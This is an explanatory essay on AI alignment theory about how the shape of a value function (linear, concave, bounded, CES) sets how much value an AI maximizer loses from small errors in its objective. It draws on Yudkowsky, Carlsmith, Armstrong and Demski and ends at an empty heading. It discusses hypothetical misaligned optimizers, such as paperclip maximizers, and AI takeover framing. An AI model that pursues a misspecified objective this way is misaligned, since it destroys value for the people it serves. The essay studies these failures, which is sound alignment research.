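# How the shape of a value function determines the cost of small errors in AI objectives

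## What a small error in an objective is, and what the shape of value means

Researchers in AI safety often model an advanced AI system as a maximizer. It has an objective, a function that scores possible outcomes, and it acts to bring about the highest-scoring outcome it can reach. The objective will probably differ from what is truly good in some details, so it matters how much value a small difference would destroy. The best-known answer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that a future not shaped by goals that reliably inherit the detail of human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

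Yudkowsky imagined minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one part of it. A mind without boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over, would spend the rest of time replaying a single highly optimized experience. A mind that did not care whether its good feelings were about something real would feel that it had found the perfect lover or helped a friend while doing neither. An optimizer that did not value experience itself would make genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admitted he did not know whether this case is possible. He claimed that more than one such omission is fatal, not that all of them are. He pictured success as strange beings with incomprehensible pursuits, so the future did not have to look human. He has also compared the problem to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not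 connect you to somebody 90 per cent similar to the right person.

Yudkowsky thought that even a very intelligent mind would not notice the omission and repair it. In his account, the human taste for novelty is a particular product of evolution, and most maximizers would explore only as much as is efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. The essay illustrates this claim more than it proves it, and he wrote that a full defence would have to go back through 75% of his earlier posts.

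In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) later put the claim in a form that is easier to test. He considered two agents whose "values on reflection", the values each would endorse after thinking things through, differ slightly. Value fragility is the claim that, by default, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will be quite low in value by the other's. It concerns how much value is lost when an error already exists. Carlsmith distinguished it from the claim that agents with slightly different psychologies end up endorsing different values once they reflect. Either claim can be true without the other. Many different people might arrive at the same values on reflection, even if any slight departure from those values would be ruinous under strong optimization. Or people might arrive at widely different values, but the differences might do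 little harm.

Fragility does not hold for every pair of values. In Carlsmith's example, someone who wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a future that maximizes paperclips. People who mainly want to avoid suffering could also accept many futures that others would find worthless. Carlsmith thought that the usual examples and abstract arguments do not yet show when fragility holds, and the AI researcher Katja Grace has doubted that every departure from the true description of value loses everything.

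### Measuring the loss

Call V the value function: it assigns each outcome a number for how good that outcome truly is, by the standard under discussion, whether that is one person's considered values or the correct morality, if there is one. Call U the objective, the function the AI actually maximizes. Let b be the best achievable outcome according to V, and a the outcome that the AI brings about by maximizing U. If extinction has value 0, then

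fraction retained = V(a) / V(b).

A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to calculate this ratio. If we know only that extinction is worse than a, and a is worse than b, we could score the three at 0, 1 and 2 or at 0, 1 and 100, so the fraction of b's value retained in a could be a half or a hundredth. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to set the numbers. It defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is half as good as the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. A future worth 0.9 is as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction.

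The gambles yield consistent numbers only if the underlying view satisfies John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility. Any two prospects must be comparable, and the comparisons must not form a cycle. A prospect that lies between two others must be as good as some gamble between them, and mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison must not change the result. Some moral views fail to satisfy these axioms, most often because they leave certain outcomes incomparable, and for those views the fraction retained is undefined. Views that forbid some ways of promoting good outcomes can still satisfy the axioms, since ranking outcomes does not commit anyone to always bringing about the best one.

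The axioms leave the zero and the unit free. That is why extinction has to enter the formula:

fraction retained = (V(a) − V(extinction)) / (V(b) − V(extinction)).

If the best outcome scores 100, the AI's outcome scores 60 and extinction scores 20, the fraction is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or one half. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every score, doesn't change the fraction. The fraction is negative if the AI's outcome is worse than extinction.

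These numbers do not always match the ordinary sense of "half as good". Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one. Someone who would trade that world for a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction values it below one half, while someone who would refuse values it above one half. A future that retains a low fraction of the possible value can therefore still be wonderful in absolute terms.

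It also need not mean a future worse than the present. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes the loss relative to the best achievable outcome, V(b) − V(a), from the loss relative to the status quo. In its example, value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero, and resources limit the two by 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, or 6.64 in total. An optimizer that counts only happiness pushes beauty to zero and reaches about 4.25. If the state with neither good stands for extinction, this outcome retains 64% of the achievable value. It is a slight improvement if the starting point was two units of each, a total of 4, but a serious decline if it was three of each, a total of 6. A ranking of states is enough to tell whether things got worse, but measuring how much of the achievable value was lost requires the cardinal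 scale.

### Kinds of small error

An objective can be close to the value function in one respect and far from it in another. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives the extreme case, in which putting a minus sign in front of a correct specification changes about one bit but makes an optimizer seek out the worst possible outcome. By contrast, if a smooth bowl-shaped function represents the values, small changes to its parameters move the optimum, and the value at the optimum, only a little. The note's expectation for real AI systems is that a non-trivial share of the approximations they might end up with would lead to catastrophe, and a non-trivial share would lead to something good. Distance also depends on the concepts used to measure it, since two outcomes that look alike in human concepts may be far apart in the concepts an AI uses to represent the world.

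Several different errors are called near-misses. One is a mistake in the weights. In Neth's example, the value function is αx + βy, but nobody knows the weights, so the designer uses x + y. That objective includes everything that matters but trades off the components at the wrong rates. Another error is a missing component, as in each of Yudkowsky's imagined minds. Neth calls an objective that ignores some of what matters a subset proxy. He says such proxies arise because some things are hard to measure, as when schools can record test scores more easily than education.

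An objective can also be right about almost every outcome and badly wrong about a few rare ones. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes with values between 0 and 1, and an objective matches the value function on all but one, which has a value of 0 but a score of 2. The average error is only two millionths, and almost any test on randomly drawn outcomes would miss the wrong score. A maximizer that can reach that outcome will choose it and achieve no value.

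The remaining errors are easiest to describe by their results. The AI may waste some of the resources, for example by putting a tenth of them into things of no value and using the rest perfectly. Or it may do a small amount of active harm, so that a thousandth of what it builds is suffering. How much value is lost in either case depends on the shape of the value function.

### Linear, concave and bounded value

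The shape of a value function describes how value grows as more resources go to good use. Value is linear if doubling those resources doubles it. It is concave if each further unit adds less than the one before. The square root is concave, since four times the resources give only twice the value. Value is bounded if it has a ceiling. A concave function need not have one, since the square root grows without limit. The bounded example below is 1 − e^(−r/10), where r is the number of units used well. Here is how much of the achievable value each shape yields when only part of 100 units goes to good use.

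| Units used well | Linear | Square root | Bounded example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 32% | 63% |
| 50 | 50% | 71% | 99% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wasting half of the resources therefore loses half of all value on the linear view, but less than one per cent on this bounded view. The true shape of value is disputed. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on few plausible views would the loss be as small as in the last column.

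Substitutability, or how well one good thing can make up for another, is a separate property of a value function. Suppose value depends on happiness x and autonomy y, with 100 units of resources to divide between them. If value is x + y, the two are perfect substitutes and every division is equally good. If value is √(xy), an even split is best, a 90–10 split retains 60% of the maximum value, and putting everything into happiness retains nothing. If value is whichever of the two is smaller, a 90–10 split retains 20%. All three functions are linear in resources, since doubling both x and y doubles each of them, but a world with happiness and no autonomy can have full value under the first and has none under the other two. The components of a bounded function can also be perfect substitutes. Yudkowsky's examples depend on low substitutability because they assume that no quantity of bliss makes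 up for endless repetition. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar assumption when they model value as a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity.

### When an error is certainly cheap

There is one sense of "small" in which a small error can never be expensive. Suppose that U and V differ by at most e at every outcome the AI could bring about. Then:

1. V(a) ≥ U(a) − e, because U and V differ by at most e at a.
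2. U(a) ≥ U(b), because a has the highest score on U.
3. U(b) ≥ V(b) − e, because U and V differ by at most e at b.

Together these lines give V(a) ≥ V(b) − 2e, so maximizing the objective loses at most 2e of value. If the best outcome has value 1 and e is 0.01, the AI retains at least 98% of that value. The loss can reach this bound. Suppose the best outcome scores 0.99 on the objective, and another outcome of value 0.98 also scores 0.99. The AI may choose either, so it may lose the full 0.02.

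The proof does not depend on the shape of value, the number of its components or how powerful the AI is. The result also holds under uncertainty, because two functions that differ by at most e at every outcome also differ by at most e in expectation. If the AI gets only within d of the maximum of its objective, the loss is at most 2e + d. The two functions need to be close only after the best possible rescaling of U. For example, an objective equal to 2V differs from V at nearly every outcome but still leads to the right choice.

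The guarantee is useful only if the gap between the objective and true value is small at every outcome. Let x and y each lie between 0 and 1, let value be 0.5x + 0.5y, and let the objective be 0.55x + 0.45y. The gap is 0.05(x − y), which never exceeds 0.05, so optimizing this objective loses at most 0.1 in true value. Now let value be √(xy) and let the objective count x alone. At x = 1 and y = 0 the objective is 1 and true value is 0, so the gap is as large as the whole scale and the guarantee no longer limits the loss. *Bounding Goodhart's Law* makes the same distinction for a reward that is zero outside some set of states. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) An estimate that puts the reward in the wrong states can lead to large losses, while one that finds the right states but misjudges the size of the reward does little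 damage. A comment under that post objects that such uniform bounds are very unrealistic. This is the serious worry about the guarantee, because designers can check an objective on the outcomes they have seen, but a powerful optimizer may reach others.

The inequality also implies that if an AI that fully maximizes its objective loses an amount L of value, the objective must be off by at least L/2 at either the best outcome or the one the AI chose. So when a near-miss objective loses a lot of value, its error must be large at one of those two outcomes, even if it looks small on average or in a list of components.

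### The shape of the objective and the shape of value

The objective has a shape of its own, which need not be that of true value. The shape of the objective decides where the resources go, and the shape of value decides what that costs. Suppose an AI divides 100 units between human flourishing, h, and something worthless, p, which it prizes almost exactly as much. (This is not a small error, but it shows the two shapes at work.) A linear objective h + kp puts every unit into whichever use scores higher, so it all depends on whether k is above or below 1. A concave objective √h + k√p has its maximum where p = k²h, which for k near 1 is close to an even split. Only h has true value:

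| Objective | Units to flourishing | Retained if value is linear | Retained if value is bounded, as above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, k = 0.99 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Linear, k = 1.01 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Square root, k = 0.99 | 50.5 | 50.5% | 99.4% |
| Square root, k = 1.01 | 49.5 | 49.5% | 99.3% |

With the linear objective, a change of 0.02 in one weight makes the difference between a perfect outcome and a worthless one. This holds even if a small share of resources would be enough to achieve most of the possible value, because the AI with the wrong weight devotes nothing to flourishing. With the concave objective, the same change hardly matters. The AI divides its resources between goals, and the shape of true value determines whether this loses half of the possible value or less than 1% of it. Carlsmith points out that the standard example of misaligned AI, a machine that turns the universe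 into paperclips, assumes that the AI's values are linear in resources. An AI might instead get 99% of the utility available to it from a very small amount of resources, and need the galaxies only for the last 1%.

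## When the AI cares about the right things in the wrong proportions

A trade-off proxy is an objective that counts every component of value but gives them the wrong weights. In the simplest case, the AI divides a budget of 1 between two components, happiness and autonomy. Let x be the share for happiness and y the share for autonomy, so x + y = 1. The true weights of happiness and autonomy are p and 1 − p, but the AI uses q and 1 − q.

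### Linear returns

Suppose that value is px + (1 − p)y, where x and y are the amounts spent on two components. The best plan spends the whole budget on the component with the larger weight, and an AI with a linear objective spends it all on the one it weights more heavily. The AI loses nothing unless it picks the wrong component, in which case it achieves a fraction of the best possible value equal to the smaller true weight divided by the larger.

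That ratio can't be low if the AI's weights are nearly right. Say that each is within a proportion d of the truth, that happiness is truly the more valuable component, and that the AI picks autonomy anyway. Then:

1. The AI's weight for autonomy is at most (1 + d)(1 − p).
2. Its weight for happiness is at least (1 − d)p.
3. It picked autonomy, so (1 + d)(1 − p) ≥ (1 − d)p.

Rearranging gives

fraction retained = (1 − p)/p ≥ (1 − d)/(1 + d).

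An AI whose weights are within 1% of the true ones is guaranteed at least 98% of the achievable value, and one whose weights are within 10% is guaranteed at least 82%. It can get as little as 82% when the true weights are 0.55 for happiness and 0.45 for autonomy. If the AI underrates happiness by a tenth and overrates autonomy by a tenth, it gives both a weight of 0.495, so it may put everything into autonomy, which retains 0.45/0.55, or 82%, of the achievable value. An AI that swaps the two weights makes a bigger mistake but spends the budget the same way, so it also retains 82%. The proof compares only the chosen component with the best one, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of components.

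Linear value is therefore not fragile to small proportional errors in the weights. The AI that valued something worthless 1% more than flourishing lost everything, but its error was not proportionally small, because the true weight was zero and no positive weight is within any proportion of zero. If the AI gives a component no weight at all, d is 1 and nothing is guaranteed. Small absolute errors, however, can lose most of the value. Suppose the best of a hundred components has a weight of 0.02, and the AI overrates one with a weight of 0.002 by a little more than 0.018. It spends everything on that component and retains a tenth of the achievable value, although no weight is off by as much as 0.02.

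Under linear returns, most small errors cause no loss, because they change which component the AI picks only when the true weights are close. Suppose p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the AI always overrates happiness by 0.05. It picks the wrong component only if p lies between 0.45 and 0.5, and its average loss over all p is about half a per cent.

### Diminishing returns

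Now let value be p√x + (1 − p)√y. Each additional unit spent on a component adds less value than the last, so the best plan spends on both until another unit would add the same value to either. This happens when p/√x = (1 − p)/√y, or x : y = p² : (1 − p)². If the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5, the best split is even. An AI with the same objective but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 spends 69% of the budget on happiness and 31% on autonomy, which achieves 98.1% of the maximum value under the true weights.

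Since x + y = 1, the point (√x, √y) lies on a quarter circle of radius 1, and an optimizer picks the point on the circle in the direction of its weights. The fraction of value retained is therefore the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the AI's weights. In this example the angle is about 11 degrees, and its cosine is close to 1, so little value is lost. The weights 0.55 and 0.45 are also about 11 degrees from their reversal, so swapping them loses 2% of the value here, compared with up to 18% under linear returns.

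The geometric mean √(xy) gives almost the same result. An AI that maximizes x^q · y^(1−q) spends a share q of its resources on happiness, so with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it retains √(0.6 × 0.4)/0.5, or 98.0%, of the maximum value. The geometric mean is linear in total resources, so the protection depends only on value curving as resources move between the components, not on value levelling off as the budget grows.

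With true weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and an AI whose objective has the same shape as true value, larger errors cost this much:

| AI's weight on happiness | Retained, sum of square roots | Retained, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| 0.55 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.6 | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.9 | 78.1% | 60.0% |
| 0.99 | 71.4% | 19.9% |

Halving a small error cuts the loss to about a quarter, so mathematicians call the loss second-order. At the best split, moving a little of the budget from autonomy to happiness gains almost exactly as much value as it loses. The small net loss comes from the curvature of the value function and grows with the square of the shift.

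The argument needs a smooth function. If value equals the smaller of x and y, it has a sharp corner at the best split instead of a rounded top, and an AI that aims for 60–40 retains only 80% of the best possible value. Halving the error then only halves the loss. Nearly linear returns also weaken the protection against small errors, though less than one might expect. With x^0.9 and y^0.9 in place of the square roots, an AI with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 spends 98% of the budget on happiness. It still retains 94% of the best possible value, because when returns are nearly linear and the true weights are equal, even a very lopsided split isn't much worse than an even one.

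### The formula for logarithmic value

With logarithms the loss has an exact and well-known form. Let value be p ln x + (1 − p) ln y. The last unit adds equally to both components where p/x = (1 − p)/y, so the best plan spends the share p on happiness and the share 1 − p on autonomy. The AI spends q and 1 − q. Subtracting the value it achieves from the best achievable value gives

loss = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

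This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which statisticians use to measure how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. With more components, the formula has one such term for each. It gives a difference in value rather than a fraction, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an empty world has no finite score. But the geometric mean x^p · y^(1−p) is the exponential of logarithmic value, so for that function the fraction retained is e^(−loss). With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the divergence is 0.0204, and e^(−0.0204) is the 98.0% in the table.

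For small errors, the divergence is close to half the average squared proportional error, weighted by each component's true weight. If every weight is off by about 10%, the loss is about 0.005, or half a per cent for the geometric mean. Because of this weighting, errors in minor components matter less. An AI that gives a component a weight of 0.001 when it deserves 0.01 is wrong by a factor of ten but still retains 98.6% of the value. The divergence is infinite only when the AI gives no weight to a component whose true weight is above zero.

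Neth's example of happiness and beauty is equivalent to the logarithmic case. Value is the sum of the two features, but under the resource limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, each further unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, so the amount of a feature is the logarithm of the resources used on it. An optimizer with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reaches 3.58 units of happiness and 3 of beauty, which is 99% of the best total, compared with 64% if it counts only happiness. Value can therefore have diminishing returns to resources even when it is linear in happiness and beauty, and the loss from wrong weights depends on the returns to resources.

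### When the objective and value have different shapes

These small losses all depend on the AI's objective having the same shape as true value. Suppose instead that the AI maximizes 0.51x + 0.49y. Its weights are close to the true 0.5 and 0.5, but because the objective is linear, the AI spends the whole budget on happiness. This achieves 71% of the maximum value if true value is the sum of square roots, and none of it if true value is the geometric mean. An objective with the same weights and the right shape would lose only 0.02%.

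Even if the weights of 0.51 and 0.49 are exactly right, the linear objective retains only 72% of the achievable value when true value is the weighted sum of square roots. The designers gave autonomy nearly half the weight, but the outcome is the same as if they had left it out.

A little curvature in the objective prevents much of this loss when the weights are close to each other. If the AI maximizes 0.51x^0.9 + 0.49y^0.9, it splits the budget about 60–40 and retains 99.5% of the achievable value under the square roots and 98% under the geometric mean. But if its weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it chooses the 98–2 split from above and retains 79% under the square roots and only 26% under the geometric mean. When an AI underestimates how fast returns diminish, errors in its weights also have a larger effect on how it splits the budget.

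In the reverse case, true value is linear, at 0.55x + 0.45y, and the AI maximizes a concave objective, 0.55√x + 0.45√y, where x and y are the amounts devoted to happiness and autonomy. The weights are right, but the AI devotes 60% of its resources to happiness and 40% to autonomy when it should devote everything to happiness. It retains 93% of the achievable value. If its weights are reversed, it retains 89%, whereas a linear objective would retain 82%. The concave objective therefore does about 7 points worse than a linear one when the weights are right and about 7 points better when they are reversed. When true value is linear, it does better on average only if the weights are more likely to be reversed than right, and nobody would choose such weights.

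### An AI that knows it is uncertain

So far the AI has been sure of its weights, but it might instead know that it is unsure which component matters. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that only happiness has value and a 40% chance that only autonomy does. The arithmetic is the same as before, with credences replacing weights. Under linear returns its expected value is 0.6x + 0.4y, so it spends everything on happiness and expects 0.60. Under square-root returns its expected value is 0.6√x + 0.4√y. The best plan is then a 69–31 split, which has an expected value of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for spending everything on happiness. The split achieves 83% of the possible value if happiness is what matters and 55% if autonomy is, while spending everything on happiness achieves 100% in the first case and nothing in the second.

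Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the unhedged plan can be perfectly rational, although many people see it as a plain case of Goodhart's law, in which a small edge for one candidate wipes out the other. In his example, a robot moves one square at a time. One candidate reward gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% and cannot learn more, so its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Armstrong argues that someone who cares only about the right square would agree to following the likelier candidate if asked before anyone knew which one that would be, and would object only after learning that it was the left. Moving back and forth would waste turns on the square in between, while following the likelier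 candidate gives each side an even chance of getting everything.

Armstrong concludes that people who dread this outcome must know something about their values that the example leaves out, above all that returns diminish. People wouldn't trade a universe with both friendship and fun for one with twice the friendship and no fun. He then changes the rewards so that the nth turn on a square earns a reward of 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1, which declines so slowly that he describes the returns as almost linear. Even so, for any discount rate and any pair of probabilities above zero, the best policy now returns to both squares infinitely often. But returning infinitely often is compatible with spending most of the time on one square, just as the 98–2 split was.

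In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* (2022), Scott Garrabrant argued for hedging even where returns are linear. Someone with 100 dollars who can bet at even odds on a coin with a 60% chance of heads would maximize expected money by staking all of it on heads. Garrabrant suggested treating the possible self who will see heads as owning 60 dollars and the one who will see tails as owning 40. Each bets its own share, and the two bets partly cancel, leaving 20 dollars on heads. This is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, which is known as Kelly betting. If the bettor's probabilities are wrong, the expected loss on that logarithm is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the budget of 1, the rule gives a 60–40 split. With linear value, that split has an expected value of 0.52, compared with 0.60 for putting everything on the likelier case, so the rule accepts a lower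 average in exchange for fairness between the possible cases.

### When apparent over-optimization is the best policy

Armstrong listed four conditions under which people need not unduly fear an AI that strongly optimizes an uncertain objective. The AI has to maximize the probability-weighted mixture of the candidate objectives, not just the most likely one. The right objective has to be in the mixture, without an unfair penalty on its probability. The candidates have to be on a common scale. And if the right objective has diminishing returns, the mixture has to include those diminishing returns.

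Maximizing a mixture of candidate objectives can change what an AI does when a compromise is available. In one version of Armstrong's grid, an extra square is worth 0.7 under the left candidate and 0.5 under the right. An AI that follows only the left candidate, which is the likelier one, ignores the extra square because the left square is worth 1 under that candidate. An AI that maximizes the mixture goes to the extra square and stays, because it expects 0.60 a turn there, compared with 0.501 on the left square.

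Armstrong thought the condition on the right candidate's probability was the hardest to meet. Learning methods tend to favour simple hypotheses, and what people care about is probably not simple, so the true reward may start with a very low probability or be missing altogether. Diminishing returns can't make up for that. In the budget example with square-root returns, an AI that gives the true candidate 10% credence achieves 11% of the value by that candidate's standard, and an AI that gives it 1% credence achieves 1%.

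A common scale matters because some candidates are easier to satisfy than others. Armstrong's example was that raising the variable that records human flourishing is easier than making people flourish. Suppose the AI has 60% credence in happiness and 40% in autonomy, but measures autonomy in units that yield ten times as many points for the same spending. Under square-root returns, it gives happiness 2% of the budget instead of 69%. Rescaling both candidates so that each has a best achievable score of 1 restores the 69–31 split. Armstrong noted that every standard method of rescaling adds small distortions.

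A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* pointed out that the shape of returns may be hard to infer, and that getting the rates of decline wrong brings back slightly milder versions of the same problem. The 98–2 split above is an example. If the AI is also uncertain about the rates, the candidates whose returns decline most slowly produce the largest numbers and may dominate the average. Armstrong's answer was to rescale those candidates too.

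The four conditions are demanding, but Armstrong added a point that makes failing to meet them less serious. Suppose each plan is plotted by its scores under the two candidates' standards. The Pareto boundary consists of the plans where neither score can rise unless the other falls. With linear returns the boundary is a straight line, so a slight change in credence can move the best plan from one end to the other. With square-root returns it is the quarter circle from earlier, and a slight change moves the best plan only a little way along it. Armstrong expected the boundary to be flat more often when the candidates are opposed to each other, as "keep people happy" and the view that only suffering counts may be, than when they just compete for resources. In a version of the grid with opposed candidates, the best place to stay becomes a square that scores 1.5 by the left standard and −0.1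 by the right, so the robot does active harm by the right standard. He first called such cases negative-sum. The commenter objected that the scores there add up to more than those of the harmless compromise, 1.4 against 1.2, and that the problem is how low the worse-off candidate's score is. Armstrong agreed that his wording had been wrong.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different limit in a comment on the post. Armstrong's robot can't learn which reward is right. Shah wrote that if it could, optimizing the most likely reward or the expected reward would almost always be worse than gathering more information, which he thought was necessary anyway. Armstrong agreed. The budget example shows how valuable that information can be. With 60–40 credences and linear returns, an AI that could learn with certainty which component matters should be willing to spend up to 40% of its budget to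 do so, since the remaining 60% would still yield 0.60. With square-root returns it should be willing to spend up to 48%, so hedging reduces the harm from ignorance without making learning less valuable.

### How far hedging can be trusted

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski doubted that mixing many imperfect objectives is much safer than using one, since the mixture is another imperfect objective. The weight on each objective sets the rate at which the AI trades it off against the others, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the resources. A true objective with a weight below one half may get nothing if some outcome satisfies all the others at its expense. One example in the discussion under the post is an AI evenly divided between making paperclips and staples. If an object that serves as both needs much more material than either one, the AI gambles and makes only paperclips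 or only staples.

Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold holds only if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. The budget example supports him, since a candidate with a credence of 40% gets nothing under linear returns but gets 31% of the budget and 55% of its possible value under square-root returns. Demski was reluctant to make safety depend on an assumption about resources. He hoped it would help that candidates an AI has learned from the same data should agree about a great deal, which makes it harder to satisfy most of them while failing one completely, but he thought this was not quite enough either. They disagree mainly about whether designers may build the shape of value into the AI before it has learned what is valuable. If designers may do so, and they have the shape right, even quite inaccurate credences do limited damage.

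An earlier post by Armstrong (2019), *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, illustrates the effect of such a prior with a robot that loses a point for every turn it takes to reach a flag and 100 points if it runs over a baby. The robot avoids the baby but runs over vases, which its objective doesn't mention. Armstrong proposes telling the robot that the baby is one example of the things people value. He supposes that about one in six unknown objects matters, and that each of those is worth a tenth as much as a baby. The best path then takes nine turns and runs over only two objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. If the robot also notices that people keep underestimating how many objects they care about, it can raise the estimate to one in three, and it then runs over only one object.

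A robot that never resolves its uncertainty about its objective gives up some value. In the comments on that post, the writer Wei Dai asked why a permanently fuzzy objective would not waste astronomical amounts of resources on things people might value but in fact don't. Armstrong answered that it may be worth accepting a known loss to avoid a likely disaster, especially if, as he believes, human values have diminishing returns to resources. An AI that divides its resources evenly between two candidate objectives, only one of which is right, retains 71% of the achievable value if value grows with the square root of resources and 50% if it grows linearly. With a hundred equally likely candidates, it retains 10% and 1% respectively.

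One could hedge more heavily by having the AI maximize the lowest score that any candidate assigns. For two candidates with equal returns, the AI would then split evenly between them, whatever the credences. With 60–40 credences and square-root returns, this lowers the expected score only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.71. With 99–1 credences it lowers the score by almost 0.3, because the AI ignores how unlikely one candidate is. Armstrong objects to the rule on these grounds in his 2021 follow-up, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He argues that anyone with a good reason to think the minimum is safer than the mixture can put that reason into the mixture, though he admits he has not fully proved this.

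In the same post, Armstrong sorts the things that may matter into three groups: those that add value roughly linearly, those that are necessary for there to be any value, such as conscious minds, and those that are disastrous if they go below zero. Misjudging how many items in each group really matter usually has small effects, but putting an item in the wrong group can destroy all value. Suppose happiness has value only if at least a tenth of the budget goes to autonomy. An AI that suspects this will give autonomy that tenth as long as its credence is above 10%, so a credence of 15% leads to the same perfect outcome as one of 95%. An AI that treats autonomy as one more thing to add up gives it nothing, even with a weight of 0.45 against 0.55 for happiness, and so achieves no value.

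## When one component of value is left out or neglected

No bound from the previous section covers an AI that gives some component of value no weight at all. The cost of such an omission depends on how far the other components can make up for it, and economists have a standard function for this. Suppose that n components are equally important and that x₁, …, xₙ are the resources spent on them. Then

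value = ((x₁^r + … + xₙ^r) / n)^(1/r).

The number r, which is at most 1, sets how substitutable the components are. At r = 1, value is the plain average, so the components are perfect substitutes. As r falls, an uneven split lowers value more. The function approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0, and the smallest component as r goes to negative infinity. Economists call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function because when the price of one component rises 1% relative to another, the best ratio between them always shifts by the same percentage, 1/(1 − r). Doubling all the resources doubles value at every r, so changing r changes substitutability but keeps value linear in resources.

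### The cost of an omission

Let the budget be 1, and let the AI maximize this function with one component missing.

1. The best plan spends 1/n on each component, for a value of 1/n.
2. The AI spends 1/(n − 1) on each component it knows about and nothing on the missing one.
3. If r lies between 0 and 1, the missing component adds nothing to the sum, so true value is ((n − 1)/n)^(1/r) × 1/(n − 1).

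Dividing by 1/n gives

fraction retained = ((n − 1)/n)^((1 − r)/r).

With ten components, the exponent is 1 at r = 0.5, so the AI retains 90% of the achievable value. At r = 0.1, the exponent is 9 and the AI retains 39%. If r is zero or negative, a single component at zero makes the whole function zero, so the AI retains nothing, however many other components it got right. Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom belongs in this zero-or-negative range.

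The formula extends to components of unequal importance. If the best plan would spend a share s of the budget on the omitted component, the AI retains (1 − s)^((1 − r)/r) of the value. Omitting a component that should get 1% of the budget retains 99% of the value at r = 0.5 and 91% at r = 0.1. If the component should get half the budget, those figures fall to 50% and 0.2%. So as long as r is above zero, minor omissions do limited damage, and each component matters less when there are many. When r is zero or negative, the share makes no difference. Under a geometric mean (r = 0), for example, omitting a component with a weight of one in a thousand destroys all the value.

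These figures assume the AI has the right shape for the components it counts. If it treats the remaining nine as perfect substitutes, it may spend the whole budget on one of them, which has the same effect as omitting nine of the ten. At r = 0.5, the outcome then retains 10% of the value instead of 90%.

Ordinary choices give little evidence about r. Suppose one of the ten components gets 9% of the budget instead of 10%, and the others share the difference equally. Value falls by 0.03% at r = 0.5 and by 0.12% at r = −1, a difference few people could feel. Yet omitting the component entirely loses a tenth of the value at r = 0.5 and all of it at r = −1. The function also assumes that substitutability is the same at every level, which is doubtful. Someone may trade leisure for income freely on most days but refuse any trade that would leave no leisure. The loss from an omission depends only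 on how value behaves near zero, where people rarely make choices.

### What a small residue is worth

An omitted component need not vanish completely. Some of it may survive by accident, or because the AI finds it useful for something else. Suppose it still gets 1% of the resources, and the other nine components get 11% each:

| Substitutability | Retained if the component gets nothing | Retained if it gets 1% |
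|---|---|---|
| r = 1 (plain average) | 100% | 100% |
| r = 0.5 | 90% | 95% |
| r = 0.1 | 39% | 89% |
| r = 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 87% |
| r = −1 | 0% | 55% |
| Smallest component only | 0% | 10% |

Under the geometric mean, most of the loss occurs when the component's share falls from a small amount to zero. The outcome is worthless if the component gets nothing, but it keeps 87% of its full value if the component gets a tenth of its proper share, and 35% if it gets only a millionth of the total resources.

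The value preserved by a small allocation to the neglected component depends on the scale of value as well as on the ranking of outcomes. The plain product of the ten amounts is the tenth power of their geometric mean, so the two functions rank every allocation in the same order, and an AI that maximizes either one under certainty makes the same choices. But the plain product retains only 24% of its maximum when the neglected component gets 1% of resources, and 0.003% when it gets a millionth. The two functions therefore differ over gambles. On the geometric mean, the world where the neglected component gets 1% is as good as an 87% chance of the best outcome with extinction otherwise. Someone who measures value by the product would give up that world for a 25% chance of the best outcome, again with extinction otherwise.

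The sum of square roots from the previous section raises the same issue in the other direction. It ranks allocations as the function above does at r = 0.5, but its value is the square root of that function's, so with ten components it retains 95% after an omission instead of 90%. Such rescaling changes how much a residue is worth, but if it keeps zero at zero, an omission still leaves no value when r is at or below zero.

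### Why an optimizer removes what its objective leaves out

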